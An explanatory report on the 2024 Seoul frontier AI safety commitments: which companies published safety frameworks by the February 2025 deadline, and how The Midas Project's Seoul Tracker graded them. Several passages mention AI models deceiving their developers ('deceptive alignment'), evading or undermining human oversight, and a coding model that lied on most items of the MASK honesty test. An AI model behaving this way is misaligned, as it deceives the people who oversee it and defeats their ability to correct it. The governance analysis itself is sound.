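# The Seoul Tracker and the February 2025 deadline for AI safety frameworks

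## What did the companies promise to publish, and by when?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea that each would publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. On the day the summit opened, The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, launched the Seoul Tracker, a public report card on which of the sixteen had kept the promise.

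Tyler Johnston, who had earlier worked at the animal-welfare group The Humane League, founded The Midas Project in early 2024. It is a tax-exempt nonprofit that runs on donations. Johnston was its only full-time employee in late 2024, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. The group works by public pressure. Its first big campaign, in June 2024, called on the coding startup Cognition to publish a policy for evaluating the risks of its products, roughly what the Seoul companies had promised a few weeks before. The tracker therefore comes from campaigners who already wanted such documents to exist and to be strict, though that doesn't make its verdicts wrong.

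### The document and its signatories

The companies made their promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a short text that the two host governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China).

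Four more companies had joined by the eve of the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has been updated once since publication, on 7 February 2025, when officials added "additional organisations" to the list. The update note doesn't include their names, but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian startup Magic, and the Chinese developers Minimax and 01.AI. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced models, names the same twenty companies in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

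The signatories' central commitment was to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks", according to the September 2024 archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that several companies had been publishing such frameworks since September 2023, under names such as "Responsible Scaling Policy" (Anthropic) and "Preparedness Framework" (OpenAI). Each describes how the company will test its models for severe risks, and what security measures, safeguards and internal accountability it will use against them. The press release therefore asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

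The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-made audio and images. These practices have no set date, because the Paris deadline applies only to the framework.

### The eight paragraphs

The body of the text has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V are about managing risk, VI is about accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII are about openness to outsiders.

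In paragraph I the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must always do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. Each company should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider the results of evaluations by independent testers or its home government, but again only as appropriate, so a company that does all its testing in-house could still claim to comply.

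Under Paragraph II, on which the rest of the commitments depend, each company must set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must then check whether a model has crossed one and monitor how close its models are coming. The official text uses only the word "thresholds", but the Midas Project calls them "red lines", as did Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, when she welcomed the commitments in the press release. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of use or a combination of these. In any case, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The company should also explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government.

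Paragraph III is about mitigations, the measures that keep a risk below its threshold. The company has to explain how it will choose them and put them in place. The text gives two examples: changing how the system behaves, and strong security for unreleased model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.)

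Under paragraph IV, each company must set out in advance explicit procedures for when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation stays below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

An invented example shows how the four paragraphs fit together. A company's framework says that a model reaches the threshold if people with no training in biology can use it to draw up a workable plan for making a dangerous virus. Before each release, the company gives the new model to a group of such people and asks biologists to assess their plans. One model helps the group produce workable plans. The company trains it to refuse these requests, adds a filter, tightens the security around the weights and runs the test again. If the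 group now fails, the company can release the model. If some of them still succeed and the company has nothing left to try, it does not release the model. If it also cannot protect the unreleased weights from theft, it stops working on the model.

If the same imaginary company had written only that it would not release a model with "unacceptable biological risk", it would have had a threshold in name only, because nobody could test whether a model had crossed it.

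Paragraphs II and IV don't fit together neatly if a company defines its threshold by capability, as in the example. Training the model to refuse doesn't obviously bring it back below that threshold, because the model still has the knowledge. The promise to keep risks "below the thresholds" works most naturally for thresholds that measure risk after safeguards. The text allows both kinds, so readers have to check which kind each company's framework uses.

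The promise not to deploy requires each signatory to write its rule down beforehand, in public, where others can hold the company to it. That is useful but much weaker than a guarantee, because the company draws the line, measures the risk, and decides whether its own mitigations are good enough. Paragraph IV makes the decision depend on what "they assess". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the promise as a strong pre-commitment that ensures that preventing an emergency comes before the commercial pressure to release, but "ensures" seems too strong.

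Paragraphs V and VI are less specific. In V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, and to take account of new science and standards. In VI, they promise to follow paragraphs I to V and to assign people, responsibilities and enough resources to do so. A May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, assessed which companies already complied and marked both paragraphs "too meta to evaluate". That is fair, because almost any company can point to some investment and some person in charge.

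Paragraph VII requires the company to be publicly transparent about how it is carrying out the first six. It may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should still share those details with trusted actors such as its home government. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* singled out that exception at the time as a limit on the whole promise of openness. Under paragraph VIII, the company explains how, "if at all", it involves governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing its models and its framework, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

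### What the wording leaves open

The frameworks were due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The text gives no exact date, and the press release placed the summit only in "early 2025". According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the summit opened on 10 February with a forum for companies, researchers and civil society, and the heads of state met on the 11th, at the end of an "AI Action Week" that had begun on the 6th. The press release had also said that the frameworks would come out "ahead of" the summit, so the last acceptable day could be 9 February on a strict reading or 11 February on a generous one. The Midas Project used the opening day, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also gives 10 February as the deadline. That is the sensible reading, and the difference matters only for a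 company that published at the last moment. The four newcomers were added to the list on the Friday before the Monday deadline, and the UK government's note on the change gives them no later date.

It is also not entirely clear what a framework has to contain. The central sentence calls for a focus on severe risks but doesn't list the required contents. Only a parenthesis in paragraph VIII, which mentions the safety framework "as described under I-VI", links the framework to the first six paragraphs. The press release describes a narrower framework that covers how companies measure risks, when they would call a risk intolerable, and how they will keep models from passing the thresholds. A company could therefore publish a framework that meets the press release's description but falls short of the full text.

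The text also does not define "severe risks". The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed a separate statement at the same summit, which does not bind companies. According to the law firm Freshfields, its examples of such risks were AI that helps malicious people acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight. In practice, the companies' frameworks mostly cover risks similar to those examples. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

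The commitments don't specify how high a threshold may be or how good the mitigations must be. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called these aspects "absolutely crucial" but hard to write into a promise, and warned that people might not notice if a company produced a basically meaningless framework. Another gap it identified is that the commitments don't mention internal deployment, where a company uses a powerful model in its own research without releasing it. Paragraph I covers the whole lifecycle, so a careful company would probably include such use, but a less careful one could leave it out.

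The signatories also said that, because the science is moving, their "approaches" to the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future". If they do, the companies must say so publicly and give reasons. This seems to let a company revise its framework, but it would be a stretch to read it as permission never to publish one. Even on that reading, a company that dropped its plan to publish would have to explain why publicly.

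The definition of "frontier AI" gives a reluctant company a better excuse. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, that covers only a handful of systems at any moment, and the bar rises each time a leading developer releases something better. Several of the sixteen companies were never competing to build such models, or could plausibly say by early 2025 that they had fallen behind. Such a company could argue that it has no frontier model, so it has no severe risks to write about and nothing to publish. The argument isn't silly, but it is hard to reconcile with having signed, because the promise to publish doesn't depend on having a frontier model at the deadline. A company that never expects to build one can say so in a short framework and explain what it would do if its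 plans changed.

The commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's press release and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, but Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to do so. When the magazine asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when mandatory ones would follow, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

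No one was given the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Governments and outside evaluators appear in the eight paragraphs only as parties that the companies consult or inform, and none can rule that a company has failed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades several systems of AI governance, gives AI laboratories' voluntary pledges, including Seoul's, a "failing" mark for accountability because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. The Paris summit was not set up to do this checking. The French Foreign Ministry's outline of the programme lists five themes, from public-service AI to global governance, and has no item on the companies' frameworks. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, observed that discussion in Paris focused more on AI's benefits than on its harms.

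That left the judging to anyone who chose to do it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had said in the press release that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The Midas Project issued grades and verdicts. METR was more cautious, indexing the published frameworks and noting that listing a document does not endorse its contents.

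## Which companies published in time, late or not at all?

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a finished safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. xAI had published only a draft, and its full version came six months late. IBM and Samsung each published a different kind of document. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing, and there is no sign that any of them has done so since.

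| Company | Document | First published | Status on 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Published |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2023 | Published (beta version) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Published, with a revision on 4 February 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Before Meta's, probably 2024 | Published |
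| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025, probably between the 6th and the 8th | Published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Published |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 9 or 10 February 2025 | Published |
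| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft probably 10 February 2025, full version 20 August 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM | AI Safety and Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Document of another kind, exact date uncertain |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Document of another kind, exact date uncertain |
| Inflection AI | None | – | Nothing |
| Mistral AI | None | – | Nothing |
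| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | Nothing |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | – | Nothing |

Some of these dates are less certain than others because several companies left their documents undated. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison of frameworks helps to estimate the missing dates because it appears to list the frameworks in order of publication. Every date that can be checked fits that order. Naver's framework comes just before Meta's, and Cohere's falls between G42's and Microsoft's.

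The links in the same document also contain clues about dates. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025", and Amazon's ends in "final-2-9", presumably 9 February. The address of G42's file contains a number that appears to be a timestamp for 6 February. These clues show when someone finished or uploaded a file, which may not be the day it became public. A day's difference might matter only for Amazon, and only if "ahead of" the summit means 9 February at the latest.

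### The nine that met the deadline

Three of the nine companies had published before they signed, so the deadline tested them very little. In August 2024 METR noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) had released detailed policies before the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) dates Google's policy to 17 May 2024, four days before the governments announced the commitments on 21 May. OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year", according to The Media Leader, a trade publication.

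Naver seems to have been the first of the sixteen to publish after signing. The other five all waited until the last week of the nearly nine months they had.

Meta went first, publishing its framework on Monday 3 February. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the framework as "in line with the commitment" the company made at Seoul. The exact day comes from AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). That entry has the title of a later version, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates to 14 July 2025, so the February date presumably belongs to the original.

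G42 and Cohere followed around Thursday 6 February. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has a change log that dates its first version to Saturday 8 February, though the "8" is in square brackets, perhaps because someone meant to confirm it before release. The log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives only the month. Amazon came last, on Sunday the 9th or Monday the 10th. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*, a later post on its research site, confirms that the company published the framework in 2025 but doesn't give a day.

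The deadline is the most likely explanation for this rush. Microsoft traces its framework's "genesis" to the Seoul commitments, and Amazon says its framework is consistent with its endorsement of them. Some of the five companies may have published a framework even without the deadline. Amazon thanks METR for feedback during the drafting, so at least that document took more than a couple of days to write. But five companies in three countries would be unlikely to finish in the same week without a common deadline.

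Google also published that week, although it had already kept its promise. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced a second version on Tuesday 4 February, with recommended security levels for dangerous models and a first approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. The announcement calls the Seoul commitments "an important step", and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that it came ahead of the following week's summit in Paris. A reader who finds only the February document could mistake Google for a last-minute publisher.

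### xAI's draft, missed date and final version

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the one original signatory that clearly published late. In February 2025 it released an eight-page draft of a "Risk Management Framework" and promised a revised version within three months.

The draft's release date is slightly unclear. The file that METR links to has 20 February 2025 in its name, ten days after the deadline, but it probably replaced an earlier file. The promised revision was due three months after the draft, on 10 May, which suggests that xAI first published the draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened. Some press reports also get the place wrong. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, a blog post from May 2025, quotes a TechCrunch article that places the draft's release "in February at the AI Seoul Summit". The February summit was in Paris, nine months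 after the one in Seoul.

So xAI probably did have something in public on the day. The commitments call for "a safety framework" without specifying that it must be final, so it's debatable whether a draft counts. OpenAI's framework was officially a beta at the time, and the company didn't replace it with version 2 until 15 April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nobody seems to have held the beta label against OpenAI, and the word "draft" alone shouldn't count against xAI either.

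The stronger objection is to what the draft covered. As 512 Pixels pointed out, it applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it put no limits on any version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that was already in use or being built. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring, says the draft "largely consisted of placeholders". METR quotes a passage in which xAI lists benchmarks that "could be used" to measure Grok's dangerous capabilities, but the passage sets no rule for what happens if a model scores badly. xAI itself said that a revised version was needed. What it published on 10 February is better described as a plan for a framework.

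xAI did not publish a revision by 10 May. The Midas Project pointed this out publicly, and TechCrunch's article followed within days. Both the article and Gallagher refer to a "self-imposed deadline", but TechCrunch means xAI's own date in May and Gallagher means the Seoul deadline in February, so xAI is days late in the first account and six months late in the second.

The full version of xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Paris summit opened and 102 days after the date xAI had set for itself. METR marked xAI's entry "(Draft)" in March and removed the label in its December 2025 edition. xAI does not appear to have publicly explained either delay.

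The new document contained at least one rule that outsiders could check. Gallagher reports that it barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. That seems right, and claiming an exemption only after a model has failed the test is a poor sign in any case. Still, outsiders could see the discrepancy only because xAI had by then published a specific threshold.

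### IBM and Samsung

IBM and Samsung are the hardest of the sixteen companies to classify. Each published a document with "AI Safety" and "Framework" in the title, and METR wrote in March 2025 that both had done so in response to the Seoul commitments. METR called the documents "similar" to the frameworks on its list but did not count them.

METR explains the reasons more clearly in its online index. It says IBM only outlined how it already governs its AI and did not produce a framework for severe risks. It describes Samsung's document as an "on-device" framework, meaning one for AI that runs on a phone or another product rather than in a data centre. Such models have to be small, so they are unlikely to be near the frontier.

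Both companies promised a document focused on severe risks, and neither published one. They could say that they wrote about the AI they actually make, and a document like that is reasonable for a company to publish.

Which frameworks count is partly a matter of judgment, though. METR includes Cohere's, which Cohere describes as focused on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. A stricter count might exclude Cohere, as METR excludes IBM and Samsung, and a more lenient one might include all three.

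### The four later signatories and the count of twelve

Of the four companies that joined by 7 February 2025, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax had published nothing by the end of the year. Magic's "AGI Readiness Policy" comes before Naver's and Meta's in METR's sequence, so the company had apparently published it before it signed. Nvidia's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" comes last, after xAI's draft, which suggests that it appeared on 10 February at the earliest and by March at the latest. The UK government added all four names only three days before the deadline, so it would be harsh to treat a short delay by any of them as a broken promise, but this does not excuse the two Chinese companies for still having published nothing by the end of 2025.

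METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and has kept to that figure since. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen. Of the ten that were, xAI had only a draft at the time, so nine had finished frameworks at the deadline.

The number of original signatories that published anything is also twelve, if xAI's draft and the documents from IBM and Samsung count. The two groups of twelve partly overlap.

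*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, also covers twelve companies. Its summary says that they published "following" the Seoul summit. If these are the same twelve companies as METR's, as seems likely, that is wrong for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose frameworks already existed.

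METR's total also didn't change between March and December 2025. In those months, xAI replaced its draft and several companies revised existing documents, but no signatory that had published nothing by the deadline went on to publish a framework. The promise had nearly all of its effect on publication in one week of February.

### Where the non-publishers stand now

As of December 2025, METR's index still listed six signatories without a framework: the original four, plus 01.AI and Minimax. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026, on Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). It grades nine leading developers, places Mistral last, and advises both companies to "publish a full safety framework".

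Mistral has since released a small model that checks text and images against a content policy written in plain language (*Introducing Shieldstral*, August 2026). Such a tool could be one of the safeguards in a safety framework, but it doesn't replace a framework because it doesn't set out which risks Mistral would find intolerable or when the company would hold a model back.

The evidence on Z.ai is contradictory. One table from the Future of Life Institute lists the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Another, which compares companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, has the entry "no safety framework publicly found". The first table probably records Z.ai's own answer to a questionnaire, which would explain the difference. In that questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asks companies that signed the Seoul commitments to choose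 a description of their framework's status, and one of the options has nearly the same wording as the label in the first table.

Z.ai has no published framework, according to the 2026 index. It may well have internal rules, but unpublished rules don't meet a promise to publish. The comparison table lists a formal written policy of notifying a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold.

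METR's December 2025 list is the latest evidence on Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, because neither is among the nine companies in the index.

None of the four original signatories appears to have explained publicly why it published nothing, although the commitments ask companies to give reasons if their approach changes. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them, and it criticises Z.ai for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. Either attitude would make a safety framework seem like wasted effort, but neither company has given it as a reason.

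## How did the Seoul Tracker present the result?

The Midas Project gave each of the sixteen original signatories a verdict and a letter grade. By its count, six companies had fulfilled the promise, four had partly fulfilled it and six had not fulfilled it. No company scored higher than a B-. In a press release nine days after the launch, the group said that ten of the sixteen had failed, counting the four partly fulfilled cases as failures.

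### The launch

Tyler Johnston announced the tracker on 10 February 2025 in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. He pointed out that the Seoul commitments had come due that day and linked to a new website with a "tracker/report card" for the companies' policies. He invited corrections and said he planned to update the site as companies released or changed their frameworks.

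This left very little time to read five of the frameworks, which were a week old or less. Johnston's post gives no totals, so the group may have revised some verdicts between the launch and the press release.

The Midas Project (2025) issued that release on 19 February through EIN Presswire, a paid distribution service, under a headline saying that AI companies "Fell Short on Safety Promises". According to the release, the sixteen companies had pledged to "implement" their risk policies by 10 February. This slightly overstates what they signed, because the deadline was for publishing a framework. Nobody could have checked in February whether Microsoft or Amazon was following a framework that was only days old.

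### Five components, three verdicts and a grade

On its home page, The Midas Project describes the tracker as assessing progress "across the five key components" of the promised policies. It doesn't name the five there or in the press release. Nothing in either text indicates that they correspond to paragraphs I to V of the commitments, and paragraph V, on continued investment, would be hard for an outsider to judge.

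The press release does make clear what a company needed for the top verdict, since it counts as failures all those that did not "publicly fulfill every component". A partial verdict presumably means that a company managed some of the five. The verdicts on individual companies come from an aggregator's copy of the tracker:

| Verdict | Companies | What they had published |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Finished frameworks, all by the deadline |
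| Partial | Cohere, Meta, Naver, xAI | Finished frameworks by the deadline, except for xAI's draft |
| Unfulfilled | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Nothing, or in the case of IBM and Samsung a document of another kind |

The copy is consistent with the other evidence. ITU's 2025 report gives the same totals, and none of the three companies that the press release singles out for falling short (Meta, Mistral AI and xAI) is in the fulfilled group.

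Cohere, Meta and Naver got a lower verdict than Amazon even though all four published in time, so the Midas Project must have found something missing from the three companies' frameworks. The press release doesn't identify what was missing and refers readers to the tracker's webpage for the details of each rating.

IBM and Samsung got the same verdict as companies that had published nothing. The group may have read their documents and decided they didn't count, or the documents may not have been out yet. The verdict is defensible either way, because neither document focuses on severe risks.

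Johnston described the letter grades as a judgement of how good the companies' policies were on paper and, "in cases where there is evidence", in practice. A company could therefore fulfil every component and still get a mediocre grade, as Anthropic did with its B-, the highest grade given. Six companies got an F. The press release doesn't name them, but they are very probably the six with unfulfilled verdicts. If so, an F usually means that a company published no framework, and the ten companies that did publish something all passed.

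Grading implementation "where there is evidence" also made the test uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been working under their own policies for months or years, long enough that they could have broken them. Johnston had been collecting evidence of this kind shortly before the launch. In December 2024, OpenAI had released its o1 model with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. It later added a note that outside testing and its Preparedness Framework evaluations had used a near-final version of o1, not the released one. OpenAI maintained that the last changes were small and the earlier results still applied.

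Johnston agreed that the practical stakes were small, but he complained that OpenAI had edited the card quietly and left 5 December as the date of the last update. He also complained that the company was "already struggling to adhere to its preparedness framework". He doesn't say whether this lowered OpenAI's grade. But nobody could have found a similar problem at a company whose framework was a few days old, so the grades of the early publishers and the February publishers aren't strictly comparable.

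### "Ten failed"

The press release's main figure adds the four partial verdicts to the six unfulfilled ones. It is correct by the tracker's own standard but easy to misread, because three of the ten "failures" had published finished frameworks on time.

The press release is also ambiguous. Its statement that most of the companies "failed to live up to every component of the promise" can mean that they missed at least one component, which is what the tracker found, or that they missed all of them, which is true of at most six companies. The same sentence lists Mistral AI, Meta and xAI as examples, and the release doesn't distinguish between them, although Meta had published a complete framework and Mistral had published nothing.

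The same verdicts would also support a headline saying that ten of the sixteen companies had at least partly kept their promise. That would mislead too, because it would give xAI credit for a document that was largely placeholders. Reporting all three numbers avoids both problems.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter count. The companies promised a framework with particular contents, and a watchdog that accepted any document with the right title would give credit even to those with almost nothing in them. Jimmy Pham, the group's program manager, said in the release that governments and civil society have to make sure companies don't enjoy "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. Partial compliance could allow that, because a company that publishes something gets most of the good publicity. But this is also a reason to explain what Meta, Naver and Cohere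 left out, which the release doesn't do.

The Midas Project credited many of the published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the serious risks that safety experts have warned about. Its examples are misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want while pursuing some other goal.

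This praise is only for the choice of topics. The same release makes a more serious criticism, that the thresholds at all the companies, "including OpenAI and Microsoft", were vague and did not cover enough. A framework that discusses biological weapons at length is not much use if nobody can tell when a model has become too dangerous to release. The release gives no example of a vague threshold, so readers have to trust the criticism or check the frameworks themselves.

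The criticism is also hard to reconcile with the verdicts. The tracker lists OpenAI and Microsoft as having fulfilled the commitments, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If their thresholds were too vague for that, the two companies had not done everything they promised. The Midas Project may have given credit for having any thresholds and judged their quality in the grade. In that case, "fulfilled" is a fairly generous verdict, and the tracker is more lenient with the best companies than its press release suggests.

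### Johnston's reading

On LessWrong, Johnston wrote "Don't take the grades too seriously" and called the report card "one opinionated take". His organisation's press release has no such caveat. It presents the grades as findings of a "report" and lists the B- and the six Fs in its third paragraph.

Johnston was no happier with the companies, though, and found both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped". He discussed two common arguments that voluntary frameworks would help. One is that they start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety to attract staff and win public trust. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour, and the last-week rush to publish supports his view.

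The other reason is that companies can try out different safety practices so that governments can later turn the best ones into law. Johnston objected that the frameworks differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks", which would leave lawmakers with little to choose from. The frameworks have still shaped the law. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project's newsletter in 2026, notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but that these laws leave the substance to the companies. Johnston was therefore right to worry about what the frameworks contained.

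### Are escape clauses compatible with a commitment?

A few days before the launch, Johnston had made the more specific complaint that the new frameworks from Meta and Google each contain a condition that could excuse the company from its commitments.

Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought the words "commercially practicable" made the promise empty. He wrote that, with a disclaimer like that, a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks. He accepted that stating an intention in public has some value and might help turn such standards into law, but he did not consider it a commitment.

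Google describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society if only one developer used them. It says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Johnston asked whether he had missed some language in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when others do worse or when keeping them isn't to their advantage. He would have accepted both documents if the companies had labeled them as statements of what they expected to do.

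He hadn't missed any such language. The closest is the signatories' statement that their approaches "may evolve", but that covers changes that a company announces and explains. Google's clause would let the company stop following a protocol without changing the framework. The promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model that is too risky has no exception for cost or for careless rivals.

Meta's clause is easier to defend than Johnston allows. "Practicable" doesn't mean "profitable", and if Meta found that it could not afford adequate security and stopped work on the model, it would be doing what paragraph IV requires. Meta would break the promise only if it continued the work anyway. But readers of the framework can't know which Meta would do, and Meta would be the judge of what is practicable.

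These clauses can't explain why the two companies received different verdicts in the tracker. Johnston objected to both, but Google's verdict was "fulfilled" and Meta's was "partial".

A company that leaves out an escape clause can still drop its commitments later. Anthropic, which had the tracker's best grade, had promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, citing collective action problems, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Gallagher quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Google had written essentially the same reason into its framework a year earlier, which made its commitment weaker from the start but let readers see in advance that it was conditional.

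### Who used the tracker, and did anyone update it?

The tracker's most prominent user was the UN agency ITU, which cited it in a 2025 report on AI governance. ITU gave the totals for all three verdicts and took them as a sign of "uneven corporate engagement". This summary is better than the press release's because it keeps the middle group separate. ITU left out the grades, but it also left out Johnston's caveat. It attributed the tracker only to "civil society", so readers would not learn that a campaign group had made the judgements. It also placed the tracker's release after the deadline, perhaps because it used the date of the press release.

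The launch doesn't seem to have attracted independent press coverage, though several websites reposted the release word for word. The Midas Project got more attention in May 2025, when xAI missed a deadline. *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported this in TechCrunch and credited the group, so its monitoring reached a wider audience than it had with the tracker's sixteen grades.

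Academic writers don't appear to have used the tracker either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* covers the same broken promises, but it finds that eight of all twenty signatories had not published a framework, while the tracker covers only the original sixteen.

There is no sign that The Midas Project revised the verdicts after February 2025, although Johnston planned to. Its home page still introduces the tracker with the words "The deadline has now arrived" in a version that also promotes the newsletter Gallagher writes for. The lack of revision makes little difference for the six companies marked unfulfilled, since none is known to have published a framework later. It matters more for xAI, which replaced its draft in August 2025, and for Anthropic, which later gave up its promise to pause.

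The Midas Project still monitors the companies, but it seems to have moved this work to Watchtower, a dashboard where it records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's article directs readers to Watchtower and does not mention the Seoul Tracker, though it discusses both the Seoul commitments and xAI's late framework.

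## Do other assessments bear out the tracker's verdicts?

Other assessments mostly match the tracker's verdicts. Two later comparisons of the published frameworks, one by METR and one by the French nonprofit SaferAI, also rank xAI, Naver and Cohere last among the original signatories that published anything. Both differ from the tracker on Meta, which they rank level with or ahead of Amazon.

In March 2025, METR checked which of nine common elements each framework contained. SaferAI's paper, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks later that year against 65 criteria. The table shows both sets of results alongside the tracker's verdicts.

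| Company | Tracker's verdict | Common elements (of nine) | Score on 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fulfilled | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | Fulfilled | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | Fulfilled | 9 | 24% |
| Google | Fulfilled | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | Fulfilled | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | Fulfilled | 8 | 18% |
| Meta | Partial | 8 | 21% |
| xAI | Partial | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | Partial | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | Partial | 3 | 8% |

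### METR's nine elements

The nine elements are:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for those tests
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

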